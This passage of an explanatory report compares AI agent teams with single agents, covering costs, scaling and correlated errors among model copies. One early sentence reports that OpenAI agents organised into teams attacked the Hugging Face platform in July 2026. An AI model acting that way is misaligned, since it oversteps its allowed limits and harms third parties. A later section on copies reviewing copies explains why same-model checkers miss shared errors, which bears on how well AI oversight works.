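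Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He attributed the later progress mainly to more general and powerful models but didn't explain what else had changed, so outsiders have much less to examine than they do with Moonshot, which published its reward. Agents can also use the resulting skills for unapproved work. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves into teams too.

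Brown's account also supports the case for a generalist. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Brown gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit and the underlying model the rest. If he is right, an operator may gain more from a better base model than from a better division of roles. But this is one researcher's judgement, and OpenAI had not run the experiment with fewer agents.

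### Rebuilding SQLite with planners and workers

Cursor's system gives agents fixed roles but lets each role run on a different model. Fortune (2026) described an earlier version in which hundreds of agents worked as planners, workers and judges to build a web browser. Lin acknowledged that the browser fell far short of polished software. In the new version, planners divide the goal and make all the design decisions, and workers write all the code.

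For the July test, Cursor had the system rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents received the 835-page manual but no source code, tests, working copy of SQLite or internet access. Cursor then measured how many of the millions of queries in SQLite's own tests the new database answered correctly. The agents didn't know these tests existed.

Cursor tried four combinations of models. Lin gives the lowest and highest costs in the text, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the other two from Cursor's chart:

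| Planners | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

After four hours, the four databases passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and all eventually passed 100%. In two of the four runs, instances of a single model did the whole job. The cheapest run used two models, but the run with Grok 4.5 in both roles cost less than the other mixed run, so neither approach was consistently cheaper.

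Most of the savings came from the workers, which used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, while the Composer workers under Opus cost $411. Both the price per token and the number of tokens contributed to this difference. The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to price, but it also reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus run 2.6 billion. A stronger planner didn't guarantee a cheaper run. Fable 5 cost slightly less than Opus 4.8 as a planner, but its workers used several times as many tokens.

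Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model, and Cursor's founder has said publicly that the company built it on Kimi K2.5. The cheapest run therefore combined a general-purpose planner with a further-trained version of another generalist, so it is weak evidence against specialist training. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because Lin counts Grok 4.5 as one of the company's own models too.

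The software around the models made a large difference. Cursor ran its old and new systems with the same models and the same time budget. With Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when agents make incompatible changes to the same code, in under two hours before Cursor paused the run. The new system produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, planners unaware of each other had built the same parts in different ways, leaving the project with three separate SQL packages.

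Identical weights had not prevented this. To address it, Cursor made planners settle design questions before delegating and had agents record decisions in shared documents. A separate agent now resolves conflicts, and every new agent starts with a short guide written by earlier agents. An operator who saves money by maintaining one model instead of several may therefore have to spend more on coordinating its copies.

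The test can't show whether a group of agents builds a better database than one agent would. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own, for $5,153 and $20,057 respectively, but graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality.

### Whether copies are redundant

Running several copies of one model can be useful because they often answer the same question differently. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so six instances can give six different answers, and another instance can combine the best parts.

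*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argued for combining answers from different models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison between this approach and combining several answers from one model. It used six openly published models and AlpacaEval 2.0, on which an AI judge compares answers with those of GPT-4. The strongest model, WizardLM-2-8x22B, won 53.1% of these comparisons on its own. Combining one answer from each of the six models raised this to 59.1%, but combining six answers from WizardLM alone raised it to 65.7%. The same model combined the answers in both cases.

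The mixture scored lower because some of its members were weak. The worst had a win rate of only 25.4% on its own. Across more than 70 combinations on three other tests, Li and colleagues found that higher average quality and greater diversity of answers both improved the result, but quality had the larger effect. On a test of reasoning about code, a typical increase in quality was associated with a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for a typical increase in diversity.

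These three tests covered general knowledge, code and mathematics. Li and colleagues used a general model, a programming model and a mathematics model, each the best of the three at one test. The average scores across the tests were:

| Answers combined by the general model | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Six from the programming model | 59.69 |
| Three each from the programming and mathematics models | 60.04 |
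| Six from whichever model was best at each test | 62.73 |

When the best model for each test also combined the answers, the average rose to 63.81%, 3.8 points above the best mixture. This setup used the mathematics model for mathematics and the programming model for code. Six answers from the right specialist can therefore beat a mixture, but someone has to know in advance which specialist is right. Two of the 13 mixtures beat the setup that used a single model for all three tests, shown in the first row, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

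Mixing answers had no consistent effect even when the models were equally good. On the knowledge test, two general models scored about 66% each. Combining three answers from each gave 70.73%, which fell between the 71.27% for six answers from one model and the 69.01% for six from the other. Adding more answers from the same model, up to 30, sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

The tests used 2024 models and short questions rather than long tasks with tools. The copies also all answered the same question, while K2.5's subagents and Cursor's workers mostly handle different parts of a task. Agreement between copies matters less when they divide the work this way than when one has to catch another's mistake.

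## Do more agents solve harder problems or only finish sooner?

Cursor's test did not show whether a swarm builds a better database than one agent alone. Experiments comparing teams with single agents have produced conflicting results. In some, a team reaches results a single agent never would. In others, it only reaches the same results sooner, or one well-built agent does just as well for the same money. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments hold equal between the team and the single agent.

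### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose one agent writes a program in six hours, and ten copies working together for six hours write a better one. For a customer with a deadline, the team is the better choice, but it used 60 agent-hours and the single agent used six. With 60 agent-hours, the operator could have let one agent work for two and a half days, or had ten copies write the program separately and kept the best version. The operator could also have spent the money on a single agent with a more expensive model. Any of these alternatives might have produced a better program than the team did.

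The unit of cost also matters. Counting model calls gives equal weight to a call that reads 200,000 tokens and one that reads 2,000, and ignores differences in price between models. Dollars reflect both differences, but results in dollars go out of date when prices change.

### The same six hours

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, tested groups of agents on the five hardest of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, giving each group the same amount of time, six hours. In this benchmark, agents without internet access have to write a program that behaves like an existing one. The five tasks included the video tool FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc.

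The groups had no orchestrator. Each agent read what the others had done, announced what it would work on, did the work, tested it and merged it into the shared code. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and their prompts differed only in an ID number. On average, a single agent passed 19.3% of the tests, groups of eight passed 20.7%, groups of 32 passed 26.5% and groups of 128 passed 28.8%.

On pandoc alone, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. The first 127 extra agents added 17 percentage points, while the next 896 added only about four. Some agents in the largest group specialised in merging other agents' code, although nobody had trained or prompted them to do this.

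Larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, 32 agents within an hour and eight within an hour and a half. The single agent took more than two hours to reach 30% and ended at 33.9%. Every run stopped at six hours, so it is unknown whether the single agent would have reached 50.9% with more time.

Understanding AI describes a paper with stronger evidence that teams gain new abilities, released on 17 September 2026 by researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley. It appears to be separate from Agensh, which comes from Microsoft Research alone and gave its single agent no extra time. In the Microsoft–Berkeley tests, teams scored higher on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and on one task only a team succeeded. Understanding AI says it is unclear whether this holds beyond a few examples.

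### Ten small teams or one large one

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared three ways of using 100 agents: all working alone, one team of 100, and ten separate teams of ten. They kept the best result from each arrangement. Each agent used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and had 12 hours. Team members shared a forum for notes but had no roles and no manager. The 12 tasks included speeding up GPU code, formalising mathematics and attacking a web browser, and the agents could check their work with an automatic scorer at any time.

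The ten small teams beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the four tasks where the researchers also tested a single team of 100, the small teams beat it by 8% to 30%. Enlarging a single team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its score on all four of those tasks.

To explain this, Wang and colleagues treat the score of each attempt as a random draw from a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. An attempt is whatever one agent or one team produces. For the best of N attempts, this gives:

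expected best = μ + σ × a(N)

Here a(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. Grouping 100 agents into teams of ten therefore cuts the number of attempts by a factor of ten but costs only about one standard deviation, if σ stays the same. The teams come out ahead if working together raises the average by more than that. On one machine-learning task, Graph Node Classification, it did:

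| 100 agents arranged as | μ | σ | Attempts | a(N) | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 2.51 | 81.7 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 1.54 | 92.1 |

The formula predicts a lead of 12.7% for the small teams, and the measured lead was 17.0%. A team of 100 makes only one attempt, so its expected score is its average, and the operator has no other attempt to use if the team settles on a poor approach. The formula correctly predicted the winner on nine of the 12 tasks. It is less accurate where the scores are far from a bell curve, for instance because many runs fail outright.

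The results on Carleson Formalization, the mathematics task, are hard to explain by time savings alone. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100. An average team of ten scored 23.2 in the same 12 hours with a tenth of the agents, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a single agent catches up when given more time. On Graph Node Classification, doubling the session from six to 12 hours raised an agent's average only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours, also a total of 12 agent-hours, raised it by 5.4 points. This is only one task and one doubling, but it counts against the view that a single agent just needs more time.

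Teams helped less when the model was already good at the task. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, single agents came close to the top score on the easier tasks, so teams had little room to improve on them. Teams of ten did worse when a manager assigned the work. This may not be true of an orchestrator trained to delegate, like Moonshot's.

Teams of the small model beat five separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks at the same dollar cost. An operator could therefore reasonably spend its budget on either a better model or more copies of a cheaper one, and would have to test which works better for its own tasks.

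### One agent on the same budget

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reports no gain from using a team instead of a single agent. The team was one model with 7 billion weights, prompted to play three roles: a planner that set goals, an executor that acted, and a critic that suggested a correction when progress stalled. Software then improved the prompts by trial and error, using the same total number of model calls for the team as for a single agent.

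On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, the team completed 76.9% and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. The team used 32.2 model calls per task, 1.8 times the single agent's 18.0. The equal budget in the paper's title covers the search for good prompts, not the calls made during the test. The critic never changed the executor's decision. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, though that difference could be chance.

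A test of 134 tasks could miss a moderate gain. A small model playing three roles in short household tasks is also weak evidence about 128 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol writing a large program.

The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a broader comparison, with four models, five team designs and two tests of multi-step reasoning. With the same amount of computation, a single agent almost always did at least as well as any team. The Stanford researchers attribute this to handoffs between agents, each of which can lose information. For example, a subagent's short report may leave out a reference to another contract. However, questions of this kind usually fit into one context, so the tests don't cover tasks too large for one context, which are a main reason for using subagents.

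In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) also held prompts, tools and computation constant, comparing 260 configurations that differed only in how the agents coordinated and how capable the model was. They concluded that a capable enough model may gain nothing from a team, which agrees with the results for DeepSeek on easy tasks.

Handoffs also cause problems when the agents' pieces don't fit together. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents planned routes for nine robots. On one map, none of a team's ten runs without a correction step was safe, because robots routed by different agents collided. With the step, the team produced safe plans in all 20 runs, as did a single agent. The team's plans were slightly better and its median search time was about the same (440 seconds, against 448 for the single agent), but it needed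 47 answers on average instead of 28. Running three single agents separately and keeping the best plan took 326 seconds on average, against 481 for the team, but one of the 20 runs with this method was unsafe.

### What a team costs

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), Samway, D'souza and colleagues, mainly at the AI company Cohere, ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks with a lead agent that could hand work to others. Teams of only GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored higher than a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much in dollars.

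Most of these teams were also slower than the single agent. They took about 3.5 to 3.8 times as long when the lead waited for its workers, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long when the lead kept working. The gains were largest on the easier tasks. Together, these results don't fit the idea that teams mainly save time or the idea that they mainly solve harder problems. The teams may have done better partly because the single agent stopped early and did less work. It made about 20 tool calls per task, compared with 44 to 140 for a team.

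Samway and colleagues then asked where extra money does the most good. They measured efficiency as

η = (team's score − single agent's score) / (team's cost − single agent's cost)

and restricted the workers to one stage at a time. Workers that only helped with planning added 3.8 points per $100, against at most 2.4 for workers that wrote code or tested it. Workers used at all three stages added 1.4 points per $100. In ProgramBench, the agents can run the original program but not read its code, so they have to discover its behaviour by trying things out. Several agents can do this at once before anyone writes a line. On another benchmark, where the agents start with an outline of the code, help with writing code was worth the most.

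Planning workers could also be cheap. A Sol lead with planners on Luna, a much cheaper version of GPT-5.6, achieved 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of its added cost, or about 3.4 times as much gain per added dollar. When the Luna agents wrote the code instead, the team scored below a single Sol agent and cost more. Extra planners kept improving the score as the team grew, but extra coders and testers stopped helping beyond four. A mixed team of 17 agents with spending allocated this way came within 1.4 points of a strong uniform team of five at 70% lower cost.

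Cursor's cheapest SQLite run did the opposite, using an expensive planner and cheap agents to write the code. Those agents had a manual but no program to probe, so planning workers had less to discover. Composer may also write better code than Luna. Either way, an operator can't assume that the same role will be the cheap one in every project.

### How much time extra agents save

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that teams of agents mainly save time. According to Understanding AI, the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and the gains beyond that were much smaller. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of groups of ten and 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

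Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, describes the saving with a measure that economists use for human teams. If N agents work together, then:

speed compared with one agent = N^λ

The exponent λ measures how well the work divides. At λ = 1, twice as many agents finish in half the time. At λ = 0, extra agents make no difference. Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which he considers close to economists' estimates for people. The resulting speeds are:

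| Agents | Speed at λ = 0.5 | Speed at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 126 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 631 times |

Adding agents also increases the total work. A hundred agents that finish a job ten times sooner than one agent use ten times as many agent-hours, and if they finish 25 times sooner, they use four times as many.

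Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the problem is severe in research because a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing, so two teams that discover the same idea produce no more than one team would. Cursor's planners duplicated work in this way when they built three SQL packages, unaware of each other's work. A fleet's bookkeeping agents rarely get in each other's way because each invoice is a separate job, so their λ is close to 1.

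In the pandoc runs, increasing the number of agents from eight to 128 cut the time needed to pass 30% of the tests from 90 minutes to 30. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore three times as fast, which gives a rough estimate of 0.4 for λ. But the checkpoints were half an hour apart, so these times are imprecise and the true value could easily lie within Ord's range.

Using a single λ also assumes that one agent would eventually reach the same result as the team. This is obviously true for an invoice but doubtful for Carleson Formalization. If one agent would never reach that result, no value of λ describes the team's advantage.

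### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest publicly known example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The open question was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI says its system constructed a flow that starts at rest and, pushed by a smooth force, speeds up without limit in a finite time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time for about 88 hours, in groups whose members could communicate and run code. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but experts still had to scrutinise the result.

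Noam Brown, who gave the multi-agent approach less than a tenth of the credit, also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. He said a thousand might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not checked because such runs are so expensive.

Ord's exponents allow a rough estimate of how much time the other 9,000 agents may have saved. At λ = 0.7, a thousand agents would have needed five times as long, or about 18 days, and at λ = 0.5 about 12 days. A single agent would have needed over six years at λ = 0.7 and roughly one year at λ = 0.5. These figures are only illustrations, because Ord's estimate is for a different model and far smaller groups. It is also unclear whether any agent could make steady progress for a year, since the agents on Graph Node Classification had nearly stopped improving after six hours.

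Two people using a language model came fairly close without such a swarm. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, announced solutions to three closely related problems the night before OpenAI's announcement. They used the same broad approach as OpenAI. Buckmaster said that the work took a month and that almost nobody else was pursuing this approach. OpenAI reached the full result first, after spending millions of dollars on computation. This fits Brown's view that the number of agents mattered less than the model, and it suggests that much of OpenAI's spending bought speed.

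### Whether speed can turn into ability

In a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that more agents save time but argues that they add little ability to solve harder problems. He ranks tasks by how much output grows as agents are added. In the best case, doubling the agents more than doubles the output. In the next case, which includes independent jobs, it can exactly double the output. Under a power law with exponent 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents, and with exponent 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic returns are worse still, because each tenfold increase in agents adds the same few points. Naam thinks the best evidence on large teams points to logarithmic returns or less. The last eightfold increase on pandoc added four points, which is consistent with his view.

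Naam is arguing against the prediction that AI systems will soon improve themselves at an explosive rate because a data centre can run millions of AI researchers. In their model of this process, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others assume in theirs that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of improvement by 2.6. Expressed as exponents, these assumptions are 1 and about 1.4, well above Ord's 0.5 to 0.7. Naam also notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Tokens are a poor proxy for researchers, and experiments need GPUs as well as agents, so this comparison is weaker evidence about teamwork than the tests above. Naam acknowledges that the data are thin and expects to revise his view as more arrive.

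One reply is that working faster can lead to more capable models. In Understanding AI's example, a swarm of agents that runs many AI research experiments at once doesn't become more capable itself, but the next model may be more capable and may arrive sooner. The agents still have to wait for the experiments to finish. Brown does not expect research to become 100 times faster any time soon, though he doesn't rule out three times faster.

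The exchange works best where a computer can check the results. Wang and colleagues' tasks all had an automatic scorer, and according to Understanding AI, the Microsoft–Berkeley teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. The operator of the 600 agents can have ten software agents try to fix the same bug and keep the version that passes the tests. If ten contract agents interpret the same clause, no scorer can pick the best reading, and even if all ten agree, they may have made the same mistake.

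## How far copies make the same mistakes

Agreement among ten contract agents on a clause counts as ten separate opinions only if they would not all have made the same mistake. Suppose each agent misreads a certain type of clause 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two agents both misread it 4% of the time, and all ten do so about once in ten million times. If they always make the same mistakes, all ten misread it 20% of the time, and the nine extra readings the operator paid for add no information.

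Shared mistakes are a problem when one agent is a backup for another, as a checker is for a drafter, but they help in a chain, where the job fails if any step fails. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) consider two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. At least one is wrong 36% of the time if the mistakes are unrelated, but only 20% of the time if the mistakes are identical.

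### The effective number of agents

The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly one agent's error predicts another's. It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Suppose N agents estimate the same quantity and the operator averages their answers. Each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the sum is N variances plus N(N − 1) covariances. Dividing by N² gives:

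variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With n independent agents, the variance of the average would be σ²/n. The two are equal when:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This n is the effective number of agents. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| ρ | 10 agents count as | 30 agents count as | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
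| 0.906 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At ρ = 0.5, a thousand agents count as just under two independent agents. The formula also leaves out any constant bias. If every agent's estimates are always 10% too high, their average is also 10% too high, whatever ρ is.

### Thirty copies that count as one

The value of 0.906 is a measurement. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models 529 Fermi questions, which call for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers and split the error of each one into three parts:

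error = the model's overall bias + its usual error on this question + the luck of this attempt

Every copy of a model shares the same overall bias and the same usual error on each question, so averaging the copies' answers can reduce only the error that varies from one answer to the next. Leaving aside the overall bias, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the model's usual error on each question. For the median model, ρ was 0.906.

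Teams of 30 copies had a median error 1.7% lower than a single agent's, and 5.4% lower at most. If the copies had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The copies answered separately, so they could not influence each other, but they tended to be wrong about the same questions, in the same direction and by similar amounts. Once each question's usual error was subtracted, the remaining errors were practically uncorrelated.

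Discussion brought the copies into closer agreement but did not make them much more accurate. After two rounds of revision, the spread of answers within a team of five had fallen by 93%, while the shared part of the error had changed by less than 1%. Copies that revised alone, seeing only their own previous answers, improved about as much. Agreement after a discussion is therefore poor evidence of reliability.

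Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, asked five copies of a small model how long a line all the people in Australia would make if they joined hands. The reference answer is about 46 million metres. Four copies answered 2.5 to 4 million metres, although their own working implied a figure about ten times larger. The fifth answered 25 million, then saw the others' answers and divided its result by ten to match them.

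On mathematics and knowledge questions, where the copies vote, ρ averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.53 to 0.97. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, single agents and teams of 30 both got 34.3% right. At least one of the 30 copies was right on 54.4% of the problems, but a vote picks the most common answer, and adding copies only makes it more certain which answer that is.

The models were mostly small, and the prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning. Two models reasoned first anyway. Their ρ averaged 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting among 30 copies. The results may understate how much voting helps current models, which usually reason before answering.

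### Difficult questions and blind spots

Copies can fail together because a question is hard for everyone, or because their particular model has a blind spot. Another model would help with the second problem but not the first. Beaumaster and Schrater separated the two using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player secretly followed one of two conventions about what a hint means. Language models read a transcript of the opening rounds and judged which convention each player was using. The table covers players whose convention the models had some evidence about, with three copies judging each player:

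| Model | One copy wrong (%) | All three wrong (%) | All three wrong if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4 | 15.8 | 3.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5 | 9.0 | 0.15 |

From the top row to the bottom, single errors fell by almost two thirds, but joint failures fell by less than half. Beaumaster and Schrater define an effective number for this case too, as the number of independent observers that would all fail together as often as the copies do. It isn't directly comparable with the number from the variance formula. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini were worth 1.64 observers, and three copies of Opus 5.5 were worth 1.11. The better model made few occasional slips, and its remaining errors were ones that nearly every copy made.

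Differences in difficulty between players explained most of the excess joint failures. A statistical model that used only each player's difficulty and each language model's accuracy predicted that copies would fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This accounted for all of the excess for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Opus 5.5's copies, however, failed together 1.66 times as often as the statistical model predicted, which suggests that Opus 5.5 has blind spots of its own.

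More reasoning did not eliminate the copies' shared mistakes. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer, yet three copies were still worth only 1.10 independent observers. People also get the same hard questions wrong. In data on people labelling images, three people were all wrong 39 times as often as independent people of the same accuracy would have been. The ratio was 2.7 both for judging emotions and for forecasting events.

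### Many reports from one document

Agents can also share an error because they read the same source. If a supplier's price list is out of date, ten agents that read it carefully will agree on the wrong price. Bara (2026) studies this case in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many people.

Suppose a document differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each agent's reading differs from the document by a further error with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, averaging m reports leaves a variance of:

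σ² + ν²/m

Averaging over more agents can remove their reading errors but not the error in the document. If the reading errors have correlation γ, as they may when the agents run on one model, the variance of the average never falls below σ² + γν², where σ² is the variance of the document's error and ν² is the variance of each agent's reading error.

Bara had copies of a small Claude model work out a fictional company's revenue from short memos. The copies' reading errors had a correlation of 0.719. The measured variances imply a typical error of 87 for a single report, on revenues averaging about 500. If the reading errors had been independent, combining enough reports would have reduced the typical error to 50, which is the error in the memo itself. With the measured correlation, combining more reports can't reduce it below 79.

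Treating reports as independent when they are not can create false confidence. Bara combined reports as if they were independent to calculate a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report, it did so 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, the range became much narrower and contained the true revenue only 26.3% of the time. With 16 reports from 16 different memos, the method worked well, and the range contained the true revenue 92.7% of the time.

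Bara also proves that nobody can reliably detect the problem from the reports alone. Suppose two reports, each right 70% of the time, agree on a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. Their answer is 84.5% likely to be right if the reports are independent, but 70% if one is a copy of the other. The text can be identical in both cases, so an operator has to record which documents each agent used.

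### The claim that voting makes agents reliable

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) are far more optimistic about voting in *The Six Sigma Agent*. The title refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. Their system, from the company Lyzr, breaks work into small steps and has several agents do each one, ideally on different models. It then groups answers with the same meaning and picks one from the largest group. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, a majority vote among five agents is wrong 0.116% of the time, and a vote among 13 is wrong about once in a million.

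This calculation is right for some kinds of error. Suppose a bookkeeping agent gets 5% of invoices wrong. If the errors are random slips, equally likely on every invoice, a majority vote among five copies will correct nearly all of them. But if the agent always misreads the 5% of invoices that use an unusual layout, every copy will misread them and voting will correct none. The operator cannot tell which of these is happening from the average error rate alone. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share.

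They nevertheless state that 11 agents with 5% error can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the Six Sigma standard. Their own formula contradicts this. It assumes that with probability ρ all agents are right or wrong together, and otherwise their errors are independent:

error of the vote ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error if independent) + ρ × (error of one agent)

At ρ = 0.99, the second term alone is 0.99 × 5% = 4.95%, or 49,500 errors per million, which is barely better than a single agent. The mistake comes from rearranging the formula incorrectly to find the highest tolerable ρ. Even with independent errors, 11 agents miss the standard, at about 5.8 errors per million, and Patel and colleagues give 13 as the minimum elsewhere in the paper. For 13 agents, the correct rearrangement gives a maximum ρ of about 0.00005.

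Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.4 between copies of one model and about 0.08 between models from different families. Even at 0.08, the formula allows 4,000 errors per million. Real errors might follow a less damaging pattern, for instance if only some of the agents share a mistake or if wrong answers differ and split the vote. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million on invoices, support tickets and contracts, but their proof does not account for that rate given the correlations they measured.

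Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use the same pattern of shared failure to study larger teams, in which groups of agents vote and pass their results up a tree. They prove that there is a sharp threshold between a small advantage over guessing growing from layer to layer and disappearing. The threshold depends on ρ, on the size of the groups and on how much information the messages lose. They tested it only in simulations of the theory, not with real agents.

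### Copies that review copies

In the fleet of 600, the agents that check contracts have the same weights as the agents that draft them. The Hanabi results suggest how much such a check could miss. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player it had evidence about, three other copies all misread that player too 78% of the time. A checker that repeated the work would therefore miss at least 78% of these errors, while an independent checker of the same accuracy would miss 11.5%. For GPT-5.4-mini, all three other copies also misread the player 41% of the time.

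Language models that are not copies of each other may also make the same mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater summarise two 2025 papers, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues), as finding that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be worse at detecting each other's.

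However, a copy reviewing a draft can catch mistakes it would have made itself, because it can look up the clause the drafter quoted, recalculate a total or run the code. A second pass can also raise accuracy considerably, although adding more copies to the review made almost no difference in one test. On GSM8K, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that two rounds of revision raised accuracy by 26.5 points when each copy saw one other copy's answers, and by 26.6 points when each saw 29 others'. Much of this gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering, which the first prompt had not given.

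### One mistake across a whole fleet

Correlation also changes how many errors occur at once. Suppose 50 support agents each answer the same question from a different customer once a day, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, two or three customers get a wrong answer on a typical day, and more than ten rarely do. If the errors are fully shared, all 50 customers get a wrong answer on one day in twenty and nobody does on the other days. The average is the same, but a company that can correct three mistakes a day may be unable to correct 50 at once.

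The same can happen across companies that have never dealt with each other but use the same base model. Researchers call this reliance on one algorithm "monoculture". Beaumaster and Schrater cite earlier work showing that it can make decisions worse overall, even when the shared algorithm is better on its own than each alternative. Each company may have a good reason to choose the best model, but a customer whom one company's agent wrongly refuses is then more likely to be refused by the next.

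### Mixing different models

Using different models instead of copies reduces the correlation between errors. On the Fermi questions, ρ fell from 0.906 for two copies to 0.591 for two different models. Thirty agents with that lower correlation count as 1.65 independent agents, compared with 1.1 for copies. That is still very few, because different models also tended to be wrong about the same questions.

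Whether a mixture helps depends on the alternative. It usually beats its average member, but the operator could have used the best one:

| Test | Average member | Best member | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models (accuracy) | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Mathematics and knowledge, five models (accuracy) | 61.0% | 86.8% | 83.2% |
| Fermi questions, five models of 7 to 8 billion weights (error, lower is better) | 1.95 | 1.80 | 1.45 |

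The first row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from 12 developers on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen independent models with the average accuracy would have reached about 98% by majority vote. The actual vote was far less accurate because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's failure to beat the best model to correlated errors. Weak models also contributed, since the votes of models that scored below 60% counted as much as the vote of the one that scored 90.5%.

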